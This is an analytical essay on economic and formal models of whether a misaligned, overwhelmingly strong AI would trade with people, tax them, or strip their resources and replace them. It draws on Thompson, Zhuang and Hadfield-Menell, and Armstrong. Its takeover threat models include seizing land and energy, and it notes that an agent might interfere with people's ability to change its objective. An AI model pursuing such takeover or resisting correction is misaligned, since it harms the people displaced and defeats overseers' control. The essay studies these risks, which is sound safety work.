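Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that their agent would trade only as long as it gained more by trading than by taking. They are replying to Waser and Hall, who expected powerful AIs to trade with people. Suppose the agent can buy ore from a region for 3 units of energy and use the ore to save 8, a net gain of 5. If it can seize the region's whole stock for 6 units and save 20, it gains 14 and has no reason to buy. If the inhabitants defend themselves so well that seizure takes 16 units, the agent would gain only 4 by seizing the ore, less than the 5 it gains by buying, so it trades.

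Trade might well be the easiest way for a machine to get resources from people, provided the machine isn't much more powerful than the whole human race. If an agent could rearrange the region where people live and nobody could stop it, it would do so whenever that brought in more resources than trade, with little regard for whether people could still live there.

Theorem 2 doesn't distinguish trading from robbery. An agent that buys or steals ore gets back something it didn't put in, so both are non-null actions. Waser and Hall could therefore accept the theorem and still be right about how the agent would behave. To settle the dispute, we need to know what the agent gains by each method and how people can change those gains.

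### Sanctions

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson imagines an AI that gives human welfare zero weight and wants zinc, which people own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can either do nothing or take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The numbers in this table are invented, but they follow his ranking of the payoffs.

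| What happens | Payoff to the AI | Payoff to people |
|---|---|---|
| The AI trades | $E_a = 4$ | $E_h = 6$ |
| The AI steals and people do nothing | $S_a = 10$ | $-H_h = -8$ |
| The AI steals and people punish it | $-P_a = -5$ | $-C_h = -3$ |

We start with the last decision. After a theft, people lose 3 if they punish the AI and 8 if they don't, so they punish it. The AI foresees that it would lose 5 by stealing the zinc and gain 4 by buying it, so it buys. If people would lose 12 by punishing the AI, they would tolerate the theft, and the AI would steal. So the AI buys instead of stealing when the threat of punishment is credible ($C_h < H_h$) and the punishment would leave it worse off than trade would.

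Thompson accepts that people might tolerate small thefts, as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would take too many resources. An AI could try to exploit this by stealing a little at a time, always less than people would lose by responding. Thompson's game has only one round, so it doesn't cover repeated thefts. People who expected a hundred small thefts would have reason to punish the first one even at a loss.

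### Rivals

Suppose the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs exist elsewhere. People can move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory, and the game repeats forever. The local AI can steal everything, or it can "skim", taking little enough that people stay.

Let $S_a$ be what it gets in a round when it steals everything, $T_a$ what it gets when it skims, and $s_a$ what it gets in each later round after people have fled. The AI also discounts the future. Its discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, says how much a gain in the next round is worth compared with the same gain now. The AI skims if the total value of skimming for ever is at least as large as the value of one big theft followed by poor returns:

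$$\frac{T_a}{1-\delta} \ge S_a + \frac{\delta s_a}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad \delta(S_a - s_a) \ge S_a - T_a$$

Suppose the AI can get 40 a round by skimming, or 100 once by stealing everything and then 10 a round after people have fled. It skims if $\delta$ is at least $60/90$, or about 0.67, and steals everything if it is less patient than that.

Fleeing to a rival helps people only if the rival takes less than the AI they are escaping. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less if it has less use for zinc, is more benevolent, or is comparatively better at stealing, but he has to assume that such a rival exists. People can also take only their skills and some equipment with them, not the ore or the land. An AI that mainly wanted the land would prefer them to leave.

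Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are more pessimistic about competition between AIs. They expect small differences between AIs to compound as each one improves itself and acquires more computing power, until one may dominate the rest. They think people would fare badly even if several AIs kept each other in check for a long time. They state this briefly and don't model it, so it is a reason to doubt that competition would protect people but doesn't refute Thompson's result.

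### A monopolist with a lasting interest

If people have nowhere to go, Thompson's AI may still have a reason not to take everything. His argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who pointed out in 1993 that rulers gain from having productive subjects if they expect to keep taking from them. If people lose everything they make, they will make less. The AI therefore chooses between stealing everything and "taxing", which leaves people enough to give them a reason to keep producing.

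The same inequality applies, with $T_a$ as the tax and $s_a$ as what the AI can take from people who have largely stopped producing. With the same numbers, the AI taxes if $\delta$ is at least 0.67. It might even commit to a fixed tax schedule if people would then produce enough extra zinc to offset what it gave up.

Thompson thinks such an AI would probably be patient enough. Unlike people, a digital mind can have backups and no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. This also leads him to criticise proposals to build AIs with short-term preferences, which other researchers hope would make them less inclined to seek power. He argues that if an AI with short-term preferences became powerful anyway, it would take resources more harmfully.

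He doesn't claim that people would enjoy this arrangement. The same reasoning applies to a slave-owner, and he says an AI that enslaved people would provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that this increased what it could extract from them. This incentive doesn't protect anyone whose upkeep takes more resources than they will produce.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's hardest case, the AI is too strong to punish and has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak control over the same zinc. It has no future income from these people to protect, but it can steal only zinc that already exists.

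People therefore produce only what they need to live on. The AI can steal that small amount for a payoff of $s_a$, ignore people and look elsewhere for $I_a$, or pay them now for zinc that they will make later. If a full trade is worth $E_a$ and the AI discounts the later delivery by a factor $\beta$, it pays in advance when

$$\beta E_a \ge I_a, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \beta \ge \frac{I_a}{E_a}$$

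For example, if the trade is worth 50 and the AI can get 30 elsewhere, $\beta$ must be at least 0.6. A less patient AI ignores people, who stay poor but alive. Thompson adapted this from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.

People might take the AI's payment and then not make the zinc. Thompson says they never would, because the AI would come back and seize what little they had. However, he assigns them the same gain from the payment whether or not they do the work. If making the zinc took more effort than their few possessions were worth, they would do better to break the promise, and an AI that foresaw this wouldn't pay them.

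Thompson concludes from these cases that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't impose credible sanctions, people can't leave, and the AI is too impatient to care about what they could produce later. He therefore thinks catastrophe is far from certain, even if the AI is misaligned and overwhelmingly strong.

### How much patience is enough?

In the zinc example, a discount factor of 0.67 was enough to protect people, but that figure depends on the example's numbers. Economists who study fisheries and forests have worked out what happens when the stock grows slowly. In the classic result, from Colin Clark's *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973), an owner who values a stock only for profit will liquidate it if it grows more slowly than the discount rate, provided that the last units are still profitable to harvest.

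Suppose a forest contains timber worth \$100 million and grows by 3 per cent a year. The owner can cut only the new growth and earn \$3 million a year for ever. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that income is worth

$$\frac{3}{0.05} = 60 \text{ million dollars}$$

today. If the owner fells everything now and invests the \$100 million at 5 per cent, the income is \$5 million a year. So the owner fells the forest, even though nobody else can get at it and it would have paid out for ever. If the forest grew by 6 per cent, the income would be worth \$120 million and the owner would keep it.

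Thompson's inequality gives almost the same answer. If we put in 100 for stripping, 3 for the yearly harvest and 0 for what is left after stripping, the AI preserves the forest only if $\delta$ is at least 0.97, a discount rate of about 3 per cent. At a rate of 5 per cent, $\delta$ is about 0.95, and the AI would tax the zinc producers and fell the forest.

Most stocks don't grow at one fixed rate. Fish multiply quickly when there are few of them and slowly when the sea is full. Suppose a stock of $S$ tonnes grows each year by $0.12\,S(1 - S/1000)$ tonnes, and catching fish costs nothing. An owner who doesn't discount the future keeps 500 tonnes, because growth is greatest there. An owner who discounts at 5 per cent keeps reducing the stock until one more tonne in the sea would add just 5 per cent of a tonne to next year's growth:

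$$0.12\left(1 - \frac{S}{500}\right) = 0.05$$

That leaves about 292 tonnes. If we replace 0.12 with 0.03, a stock of any size earns less than 5 per cent, so the owner keeps none. Even an owner who preserves the fish therefore reduces them to the most profitable stock, well below the 1,000 tonnes that would be there if nobody fished.

Even a patient AI could strip the forest like the impatient owner if it had a better investment. Suppose it cares only about how much it has after 20 years, and machines that build more machines give it a return of 20 per cent a year. If it fells the forest now and invests the 100, it ends with about 3,800. If it cuts only the growth and invests 3 each year, it ends with about 660, including the forest.

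This weakens Thompson's argument that long-lived AIs would be patient. A long life may remove one reason to prefer gains now, but the AI could still put the money to other uses. Growiec and Prettner think that a fully automated economy could eventually grow about as fast as computing power accumulates, which they put at 20 to 30 per cent a year historically. For an economy that still depends on human decisions, they use 1.75 per cent. If those figures are anywhere near right, an AI that could sell off the human economy and build computers would earn more by doing so than by preserving it, as the owner of a slow-growing forest can earn more by felling it and investing the proceeds. Physical limits will eventually slow the growth of computing, but the AI may have sold off the human economy by then.

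### When the last units don't pay

Clark's result holds only if the last units are worth harvesting, and often they aren't. *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (Sinn, 1982) criticised an influential model in which slow growth alone seemed enough to drive a species extinct. The model assumed that a small enough crew could always make a profit, however few fish remained. Sinn replied that fish become harder to find as their numbers fall, whatever the size of the crew. Suppose catching a fish costs \$1 when 1,000 are left, \$2 when 500 are left and \$10 when 100 are left. If a fish sells for \$10, even a very impatient owner stops fishing when 100 are left.

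Sinn noted that this doesn't apply to animals that gather in dense shoals, such as the Peruvian anchovy, because they may be easy to catch down to the last one. Most of what an AI might want from people is more like the anchovy than the scattered fish, because farmland, power stations and mines don't become harder to find as they become rarer, though people themselves might.

Rising cost does not always save the species either. Many populations die out once they fall below some minimum size. If that minimum is 150 fish, the species is lost even though fishing stops when 100 are left. Cropper (1988) proves in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* that an owner may then do best to finish off the stock, whatever the discount rate, if the stock starts close enough to the minimum and the fish below that level are still profitable to catch. Near the minimum, the stock grows so slowly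 that the owner would wait too long for a good harvest. Cropper also shows that a high discount rate need not lead to extinction. If each extra fish caught in a year is worth less than the one before, an owner with a large stock may prefer to spread out the catch and keep the species going.

According to *The economics of species extinction*, a 2023 review by Fraser, Roberts and Brock, rising costs make many researchers doubt that harvesting alone often wipes out a species. In most cases people also destroy its habitat. The review quotes the economist Timothy Swanson, who wrote in 1994 that a species dies out because people see it as "an inferior asset". This can happen when they find a better use for the land it lives on.

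### Is human output worth the space?

Thompson's models leave out this kind of loss because their payoffs measure only how much zinc the AI gets from people, or could get by leaving them alone. They don't include what it could do with the land, matter and energy that keep people alive.

We can add that option to the monopolist's choice. As before, the AI can steal everything, which gets it 100 immediately and 10 a round afterwards, or it can tax, which gets it 40 a round. Now it can also steal everything and spend 150 on machines that take over the whole region. This kills everyone and gets the AI 60 a round from the next round onwards. The table gives the total value of each plan.

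| Discount factor | Steal | Tax | Replace people | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | 10 | Steal |
| 0.7 | 123 | 133 | 90 | Tax |
| 0.9 | 190 | 400 | 490 | Replace people |

Patience now protects people only up to a point. An AI with a discount factor between about 0.67 and 0.82 taxes them, while a more patient one invests in machines to replace them. If the machines yielded 35 a round instead of 60, the AI wouldn't replace people however patient it was. So a patient AI's choice depends on whether people produce more for it than machines could with the same resources.

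Thompson expects human output to stay valuable because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can make either 10 units of zinc or 100 designs for new machines in an hour, while a person can make 1 unit of zinc and no designs. The AI makes zinc ten times faster, but it gives up 10 designs for each unit it makes. It therefore does better to design machines and get its zinc from people whenever they will trade a unit for fewer than 10 designs.

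This is correct as long as the AI's hours are scarce and people are there anyway. But the AI may be able to copy itself or build simple machines for dull work. It would then have to choose between using energy to support a person and using it to run another machine. If the energy that supports one person, who makes 1 unit of zinc an hour, could run a machine that makes 10, the AI loses 9 units an hour by supporting the person. Comparative advantage shows how two parties should divide up the work, but it doesn't imply that the AI should keep supplying the person with energy.

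Trade might not keep people alive even if nobody robbed them. Growiec and Prettner write that once machines can do all the work, people will find jobs only while their labor costs no more than machines, and they expect it to cost more eventually. If a machine does a job for \$1 a day, nobody will pay a person much more than that, so a worker whose food costs \$3 a day can't live on the wage. People who owned land or machines could still live on rent, but only if the AI respected their ownership.

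Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite a figure for sunlight on land of about $10^7$ joules per square metre a day, which allows a rough estimate of the land that people and machines would need. That is about 116 watts per square metre, and panels that convert a fifth of it would supply 23 watts. A machine that did one person's work on 1,000 watts would therefore need 43 square metres of panels. A person who lived off only 1,000 square metres of land would use as much space as 23 such machines. This estimate leaves out what it takes to make the machines and panels, and the 1,000 watts is a guess. It also assumes that the AI has run out of better places to put the panels. Still, once land was scarce, human work would have to be worth a great deal to justify the land a person needs.

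The same problem affects payment in advance. Thompson assumes that an AI would gain less by stealing from people who live at subsistence than by ignoring them, because they have so little that it could use its energy and attention better elsewhere. But people who have little zinc still live on land that contains the ore. They can threaten to stop making goods, but this deters only an AI that wants those goods, since they can't withhold sunlight or minerals.

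### An AI that doesn't need people

Growiec and Prettner model an AI that wants something other than what keeps people alive. Let $C^{\dagger}$ be the amount of this other good, such as paperclips. Once the AI controls the economy, it chooses $C^{\dagger}$ over time to maximise

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\, u(C^{\dagger}(t))\, dt \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \dot K = Y - C^{\dagger} - dK$$

Here $Y$ is total output, $K$ is the stock of machines and computers, $d$ is the rate at which they wear out, and $\rho$ is the AI's discount rate. In the second equation, whatever output the AI doesn't turn into paperclips or use for repairs goes into more machines. Human consumption appears in neither equation. The AI diverts all energy and materials to producing paperclips, people get nothing to live on, and their chance of survival in the model is zero from the moment of takeover.

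Patience does not change this result. A patient AI builds more machines first and an impatient one makes paperclips sooner, but neither has any reason to feed people. In Thompson's model, by contrast, the monopolist kept people alive because it was patient.

The two models differ mainly in what people contribute. Thompson's AI gets its zinc from them. In Growiec and Prettner's more general account of production, people and computers can both do mental work, and the total is

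$$A(hN + \psi\chi K)$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $h$ their average skill, $\chi K$ is the amount of computing power and $\psi$ the efficiency of its programs, and $A$ is the general level of technology. Computing power can keep growing when the population doesn't. If people do half the mental work at first, and computing power grows by 20 per cent a year while everything else stays fixed, their share falls to about 2.5 per cent after 20 years.

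This suggests that immediate extinction is too strong a conclusion for an AI that takes over early. If people were still doing half the mental work, an AI that let them die would lose that half at once, so it would have good reason to feed them until it could replace them. Growiec and Prettner avoid this problem by assuming an AI that already does every valuable task better than people. Thompson's reasoning fits the period before that better, but the restraint he describes would last only as long as the AI needed human work.

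Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI in his conclusion. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, but could still do great damage as a by-product of its work, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the greater the damage, the more they would be willing to pay. But an AI that doesn't need anything people make may still want their land and energy. To pay it, people would also need something it wanted and couldn't take.

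## What happens to things the objective leaves out?

The region model assumes that the agent is indifferent to the forest. But machines get their goals from designers, who write down only some of what they want. Someone who loves forests could still build a machine that is indifferent to them, by forgetting to mention trees or by not knowing how to measure what is good about forests.

Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when a system optimises a function of $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the outcome. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because that included his food.

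### Sharing a budget

Suppose a designer wants both apples and wildflower meadow from 100 hectares of land, but tells a machine only to grow as many apples as possible. Each hectare of orchard yields 5 tonnes. If $x$ is the area of orchard and $y$ the area of meadow, the machine maximises $5x$ subject to $x + y \le 100$. The best plan is $x = 100$ and $y = 0$, because each hectare of meadow would reduce the harvest by 5 tonnes.

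Two changes to the farm example show why Russell needed the word "often". In the first, the meadow is on slopes too steep for apple trees. What happens to the slopes doesn't affect the harvest, so the machine has no reason to clear them or look after them.

Now suppose instead that the meadow could be orchard, but feeds the bees that pollinate the trees. If each hectare of orchard yields an extra 0.1 tonnes for every hectare of meadow, the total harvest is

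$$(100 - y)(5 + 0.1y)$$

This is largest at $y = 25$, where the machine gets 562.5 tonnes instead of 500. It keeps a quarter of the land as meadow, although its objective doesn't include meadows.

The objective can also leave out a property of the thing being produced. *Edge instantiation* gives the example of a machine that has to maximise the number of smiles. The objective doesn't include their size, and smaller smiles leave room for more, so the best plan makes each one as small as possible.

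A footnote to *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, in Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, makes the stronger claim that the fundamental theorem of linear programming makes Russell's outcome certain when the objective is linear and the possible states form a convex polygon. This goes too far, because the theorem guarantees only that some best solution lies at a corner, and a corner needn't be extreme in every variable. For example, in a triangle with corners at $(0, 0)$, $(0, 10)$ and $(10, 5)$, $x$ is largest at $(10, 5)$, where $y$ is in the middle of its range.

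*AGI is likely to be cautious* raises a different objection, that extremes are likely only if the agent knows its environment perfectly. An agent that might later need a resource, such as a meadow, has a reason to wait before doing anything irreversible to it. The essay concedes that this may not help people much, since an AI could store human DNA and then treat the destruction of humans as reversible. One commenter added that a machine could take unbreakable control of the Earth without killing anyone, then take its time deciding what to do. An agent may therefore be able to keep its options open without leaving things as they are.

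### A model with many features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned Russell's observation into a model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In the model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each feature people care about. People's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and rises with every feature. Each feature $i$ has a floor $b_i$, the lowest value it can take.

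Resources are limited, so people can't have everything at once. A state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the constraint function $C$ is continuous and increases with each feature.

The designer can put only $J$ features in the objective, where $J$ is less than $L$. The agent maximises $\tilde U$, a proxy for $U$ that depends only on those $J$ features and rises with each of them. The agent starts from some initial state and changes the world gradually, staying within the limits, until $\tilde U$ is as high as it can get or grows without bound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route the agent takes.

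Their Theorem 1 shows that if an agent settles at a final state, every feature the objective leaves out is at its lowest possible value there. If an omitted feature were still above that value, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature in the objective. This would increase its score, so the agent wouldn't have settled there.

This conclusion is stronger than the region model's theorems, which guarantee only that the agent takes something, because it rests on a stronger assumption. $C$ rises with every feature, so lowering any omitted feature always frees resources without using any. The model therefore cannot represent a forest that takes 6 units of energy to fell and yields only 5, or a meadow on slopes where nothing else will grow.

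In the Alignment Newsletter, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out the link between the two models. The system takes the resources that supported the omitted feature and uses them elsewhere, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent does with a region of weight 0. Here, though, the indifference comes from the mismatch between $U$ and $\tilde U$, and since the model includes $U$, we can work out how much people lose.

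### Why things improve before they get worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of these four features. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four features can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

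We can add some numbers. Suppose that revenue and quality both start at 1, that diversity and well-being both start at 7, and that no feature can fall below 0. The starting state uses the whole budget, since $1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100$. If the agent raises revenue and quality together and takes equally from the other two, this is what happens:

| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Agent's score | True utility |
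|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

In the first half of the table, the agent does what its designers would want. Revenue and quality are scarce at the start, so moving resources to them helps people. The agent continues after this stops helping, because its score is still rising. In the last step, it gains about 0.14 and people lose about 1.86.

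Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with what they call the sensitivity of a feature, which is how much true utility changes per unit of resources spent on it:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

In the example, a feature's sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 1/2 for revenue and 1/14 for diversity, so a small amount of resources adds seven times as much true utility when put into revenue as when put into diversity. When all four features reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and true utility is at its maximum. Beyond that point, the agent moves resources from features where they add more true utility to features where they add less.

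Designers who watch only the agent's score can't see the turning point, since the score goes up in every row. Early success is also poor evidence that the objective is good enough, because true utility would have risen at first with this objective even if well-being could fall far below zero.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless its designers convey an astronomical amount of information about what they want. It also shows that if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy does better than the present state of affairs, even with very little information. In the table, an agent too weak to push revenue and quality above 5 would do only good.

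Whether people end up worse off also depends on their starting utility and how many features the designers leave out. With $J$ of the four features in the objective, each at its true weight, true utility ends at $10\sqrt{J}$, which is 10 for one feature, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. If true utility starts at 16, people lose when the designers leave out two or more features but gain when they leave out only one.

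### When the loss has no limit

In the recommendation example, the floors limit the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 identifies when the loss can become arbitrarily large. Pick any level of true utility $u$, however low, and any objective that leaves out at least one feature. If the floor of an omitted feature is low enough, the agent eventually brings true utility down to $u$ or lower. This holds for every such choice if and only if, for every $u$, the set

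$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly speaking, if the agent changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either unaffordable or worse than $u$.

One half of the proof is short. If the set of feasible states that give people at least $u$ is compact, some state in it gives the agent its highest score within the set. But the agent can raise its score further by lowering an omitted feature a little and using the freed resources to increase a feature in the objective. The new state is still feasible and scores higher than every state in the set, so it must give people less than $u$. This requires a floor low enough for the agent to lower the omitted feature further.

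Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give three conditions that together guarantee compactness. First, utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each feature. Second, the sensitivity of each feature never rises as the feature grows, and it approaches zero. Third, each extra unit of any feature uses at least a fixed minimum amount of resources.

The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, has a smaller example that shows the effect of the floor. People want happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, true utility is $x + y$, and the limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximises only happiness lowers beauty as far as it can:

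| Floor for beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −100 | −95.68 |

Lowering the floor on beauty from 0 to −100 lets the agent gain another 0.07 of happiness, while people lose 100 of beauty. The agent accepts this trade because its objective doesn't include beauty.

But Neth uses the example to criticise the theorem. If the floor is 0 and both features start at 2, the compactness condition is satisfied, yet true utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so people are better off with the agent than without it. The theorem covers what would happen if the floors were low, and they might not be.

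Neth also thinks the condition excludes too many cases. It fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get for people, even though an agent can still do serious harm in such a world. If we compress true utility in his example into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states, the agent still sacrifices all the beauty it can.

He gives another case in which compactness fails and leaving something out is harmless. The limit is $x + y \le 5$, true utility is $x + 2y$, and the objective contains only $y$. Each unit the agent moves from $x$ to $y$ lowers people's utility by 1 and raises it by 2, however many units it has already moved. If the objective had contained only $x$, the agent would have moved units from $y$ to $x$, and every move would have made people worse off. An incomplete objective therefore does no harm here if it contains the feature that is always the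 better use of resources.

Theorem 1 still holds despite these objections, and it supports a more modest conclusion. If people's best feasible states all have at least one omitted feature above its floor, the agent can't settle at any of them. People then get less than they could have had, though the loss isn't necessarily unlimited, and they aren't necessarily worse off than at the start.

### When the objective mentions everything

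Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that including every feature that matters in the objective isn't enough if the objective is wrong about how much one feature is worth in terms of another. They imagine a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction. It could still buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible, until nobody enjoyed the food.

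Their theorem applies to worlds where every feature has limits. If no feature can rise in a given state without another falling, then some objective that rewards every feature makes that state optimal for the agent, however little people like it.

In the recommendation example, suppose the designers include all four features but give revenue a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 1 each. The agent raises revenue to almost 10 and leaves the others at about 0.1 each, for a true utility of 10.3. That is worse than the 14.1 people got when the designers left out diversity and well-being.

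Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them. An error of a factor of 100 in a weight is also large. If the revenue weight were 2, true utility would be about 18.9, still well above the starting 16.

### Holding the other features still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. Both assume compactness, a smooth concave utility function and a smooth convex cost function. Concavity and convexity mean, roughly, that extra units of a feature don't add more utility or less cost as people get more of it.

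The first is to require the agent to leave every omitted feature unchanged. The designers then use people's true utility as the objective, with the omitted features fixed at their starting values. In every state the agent is allowed to reach, its score equals true utility, so raising the score also raises true utility.

This makes the agent safe but sometimes useless. In the recommendation example, diversity and well-being each stay at 7 and together use 98 of the 100 units of budget. Revenue and quality already split the remaining 2 units in the best way, so the agent can't improve anything. If the four features had started at 1, 7, 5 and 5, it could have evened out the first two and raised true utility from 18 to 20. The method helps when resources are unused or poorly divided among the features in the objective, but it rules out the trades that produced all the early gains in the table.

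It is also hard to carry out, because the agent has to keep many features unchanged that nobody has listed for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention attempts to approximate this by penalising changes to the world in general, and expect a robust version to remain difficult.

### Revising the objective along the way

The other way to avoid this problem is for people to check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the objective, replace it or switch the agent off.

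Without further assumptions, inspecting the agent periodically does not guarantee that people avoid a loss. Between two inspections, the agent could destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue, since any increase improves its score. People can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching the agent off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which doesn't change any feature more than it needs to for the score it achieves. It may still reduce diversity, but only to increase revenue or quality. If people put the $J$ most sensitive features in the objective, any sufficiently small improvement in the agent's score also improves true utility. People have to update the objective before the agent moves too far, so the agent must work slowly enough for them to react. It also mustn't interfere with their ability to change its objective. A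 capable agent might well interfere, because a new objective would usually lead to a lower score on the old one.

Under these conditions, the designers in our example can list revenue and quality, let the agent work until all four features reach 5, and switch it off at the maximum utility of 20. But the guarantee stops holding when the top $J + 1$ features are equally sensitive, which can happen far from the best state. Suppose revenue, quality and diversity all start at 1, and well-being starts at $\sqrt{97}$ (about 9.85). Well-being is then too high relative to the other features, but if the objective lists revenue and quality, an efficient agent might take from diversity instead of well-being. It could reduce diversity to 0 and raise revenue and quality to about 1.22 each, which would lower true utility from 12.8 to 12.3.

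Combining the two methods solves this. At each step people list the most sensitive and the least sensitive feature, and the agent holds everything else still:

| Step | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.85 | 12.8 |
| List revenue and well-being | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| List quality and well-being | 7 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 18 |
| List revenue and diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

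Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always converges to the best outcome for people, even though the objective never contains more than a few features at a time.

The procedure deals with only one of the reasons objectives are incomplete. To choose the right features at each step, people have to know how sensitive all of them are, including those they leave out. That is possible if they know what they want but can't get it all into one objective. The procedure doesn't help if they have forgotten a feature or can't measure it. Community well-being, for example, was missing from the original objective because it was so hard to measure.

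### An objective that only asks for stability

So far the agent has tried to get as much as possible of whatever its objective contains. An objective with a limited target might seem safer. In *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considers a machine that could make 10 widgets by conventional methods, 15 by working efficiently, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, or $10^{60}$ by taking over the universe. If the machine has to make as many widgets as possible, it has a reason to take over the universe, but if it only has to make 15, it can apparently just work efficiently.

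Armstrong's answer is that the world doesn't hold still. Machines break and deliveries arrive late, so the number of widgets $v$ varies. If the agent's utility is $-(v - 15)^2$, its expected utility is

$$-\operatorname{var}(v) - (E[v] - 15)^2$$

The agent can reduce the second term to zero by making 15 widgets on average, which requires nothing unusual. The first term is the variance, which measures how widely the number of widgets spreads around its average, and the agent benefits from making it as small as possible. Any score that peaks at 15 penalises spread around 15, so the square isn't essential.

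Suppose an ordinary well-run factory averages 15 widgets with a standard deviation of 2. Its variance is 4, so the agent's expected utility is −4. If the agent builds spare capacity and takes control of its suppliers, it might reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 and raise its expected utility to −0.01. Armstrong adds that people who might disrupt production are also a source of variance, and few countries would tolerate a machine that limited their power to do so. In his view, this leads back to the machine taking control of the world.

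Bostrom's agent kept checking its 32 paperclips because it was never certain it had counted correctly. Armstrong's agent could know exactly how many widgets it had and still want more control, because something might go wrong later. The variable in its objective stays at a normal value, but the spare capacity, the supply chains and the people around it may end up in very unusual states.

However, no amount of control can raise this agent's expected utility by more than 4, and nearly all of that comes from the first improvements. If its objective included even a small penalty for taking over other people's property, it would soon stop seeking more control. Armstrong's utility function doesn't penalize this at all, so the agent would go on to reduce the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01, even though this raises its expected utility by less than 0.01.

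## Do most goals lead to this behaviour?

Armstrong's machine wanted only 15 widgets and still had a use for more control over its suppliers. It is tempting to conclude that almost any goal would lead a capable agent to strip its surroundings. That conclusion combines three claims:

- Resources would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would try to get more resources.
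- A wide range of agents would take so much that they ruined others.

In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom infers directly from the usefulness of resources that agents will pursue them. Thorstad objects that agents have several goals and aren't always willing to pursue one at the expense of the others. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He does want his salary every month, but that ruins nobody. To show that AI is likely to disempower humanity, he argues, one has to defend the claim that agents will pursue resources to the point of ruining others, which is much stronger than the claims that resources are useful and that agents will pursue them.

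A utility function covers everything an agent cares about, so Thorstad's would give robbery a large negative value. To predict whether an agent will take a useful resource, we therefore need to know what it would give up by doing so.

### Which region does the agent strip?

In the region model, an agent that is indifferent to a region can add a free lunch there to its plan without loss, whatever its goals in other regions. However, the weights determine which regions the agent drains.

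In the worked example, region $h$ started with six 1s and four 0s, regions $a$ and $b$ started with ten 0s each, and the weights were 0, 1 and 3. We can assign those three weights to the regions in six ways:

| Weights of $h$, $a$, $b$ | Region burned completely | Final state of $h$ | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | $h$ | Ten X | 35 |
| 0, 3, 1 | $h$ | Ten X | 35 |
| 1, 0, 3 | $a$ | Eight 1s, two X | 38 |
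| 1, 3, 0 | $b$ | Eight 1s, two X | 38 |
| 3, 0, 1 | $a$ | Ten 1s | 38 |
| 3, 1, 0 | $b$ | Ten 1s | 38 |

The agent would benefit from more energy under all six goals, since two extra units would raise any of these totals by 1. It also burns one region completely under each goal. But it burns all of $h$ under only two goals, and under two others it fills $h$ with 1s.

The proportion depends on the list of weights. If an agent valued only one of a hundred regions, 99% of the possible assignments would give $h$ a weight of 0. Whether the agent then drained $h$ would depend on how much energy it needed and what the other 98 regions could supply.

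### Counting goals

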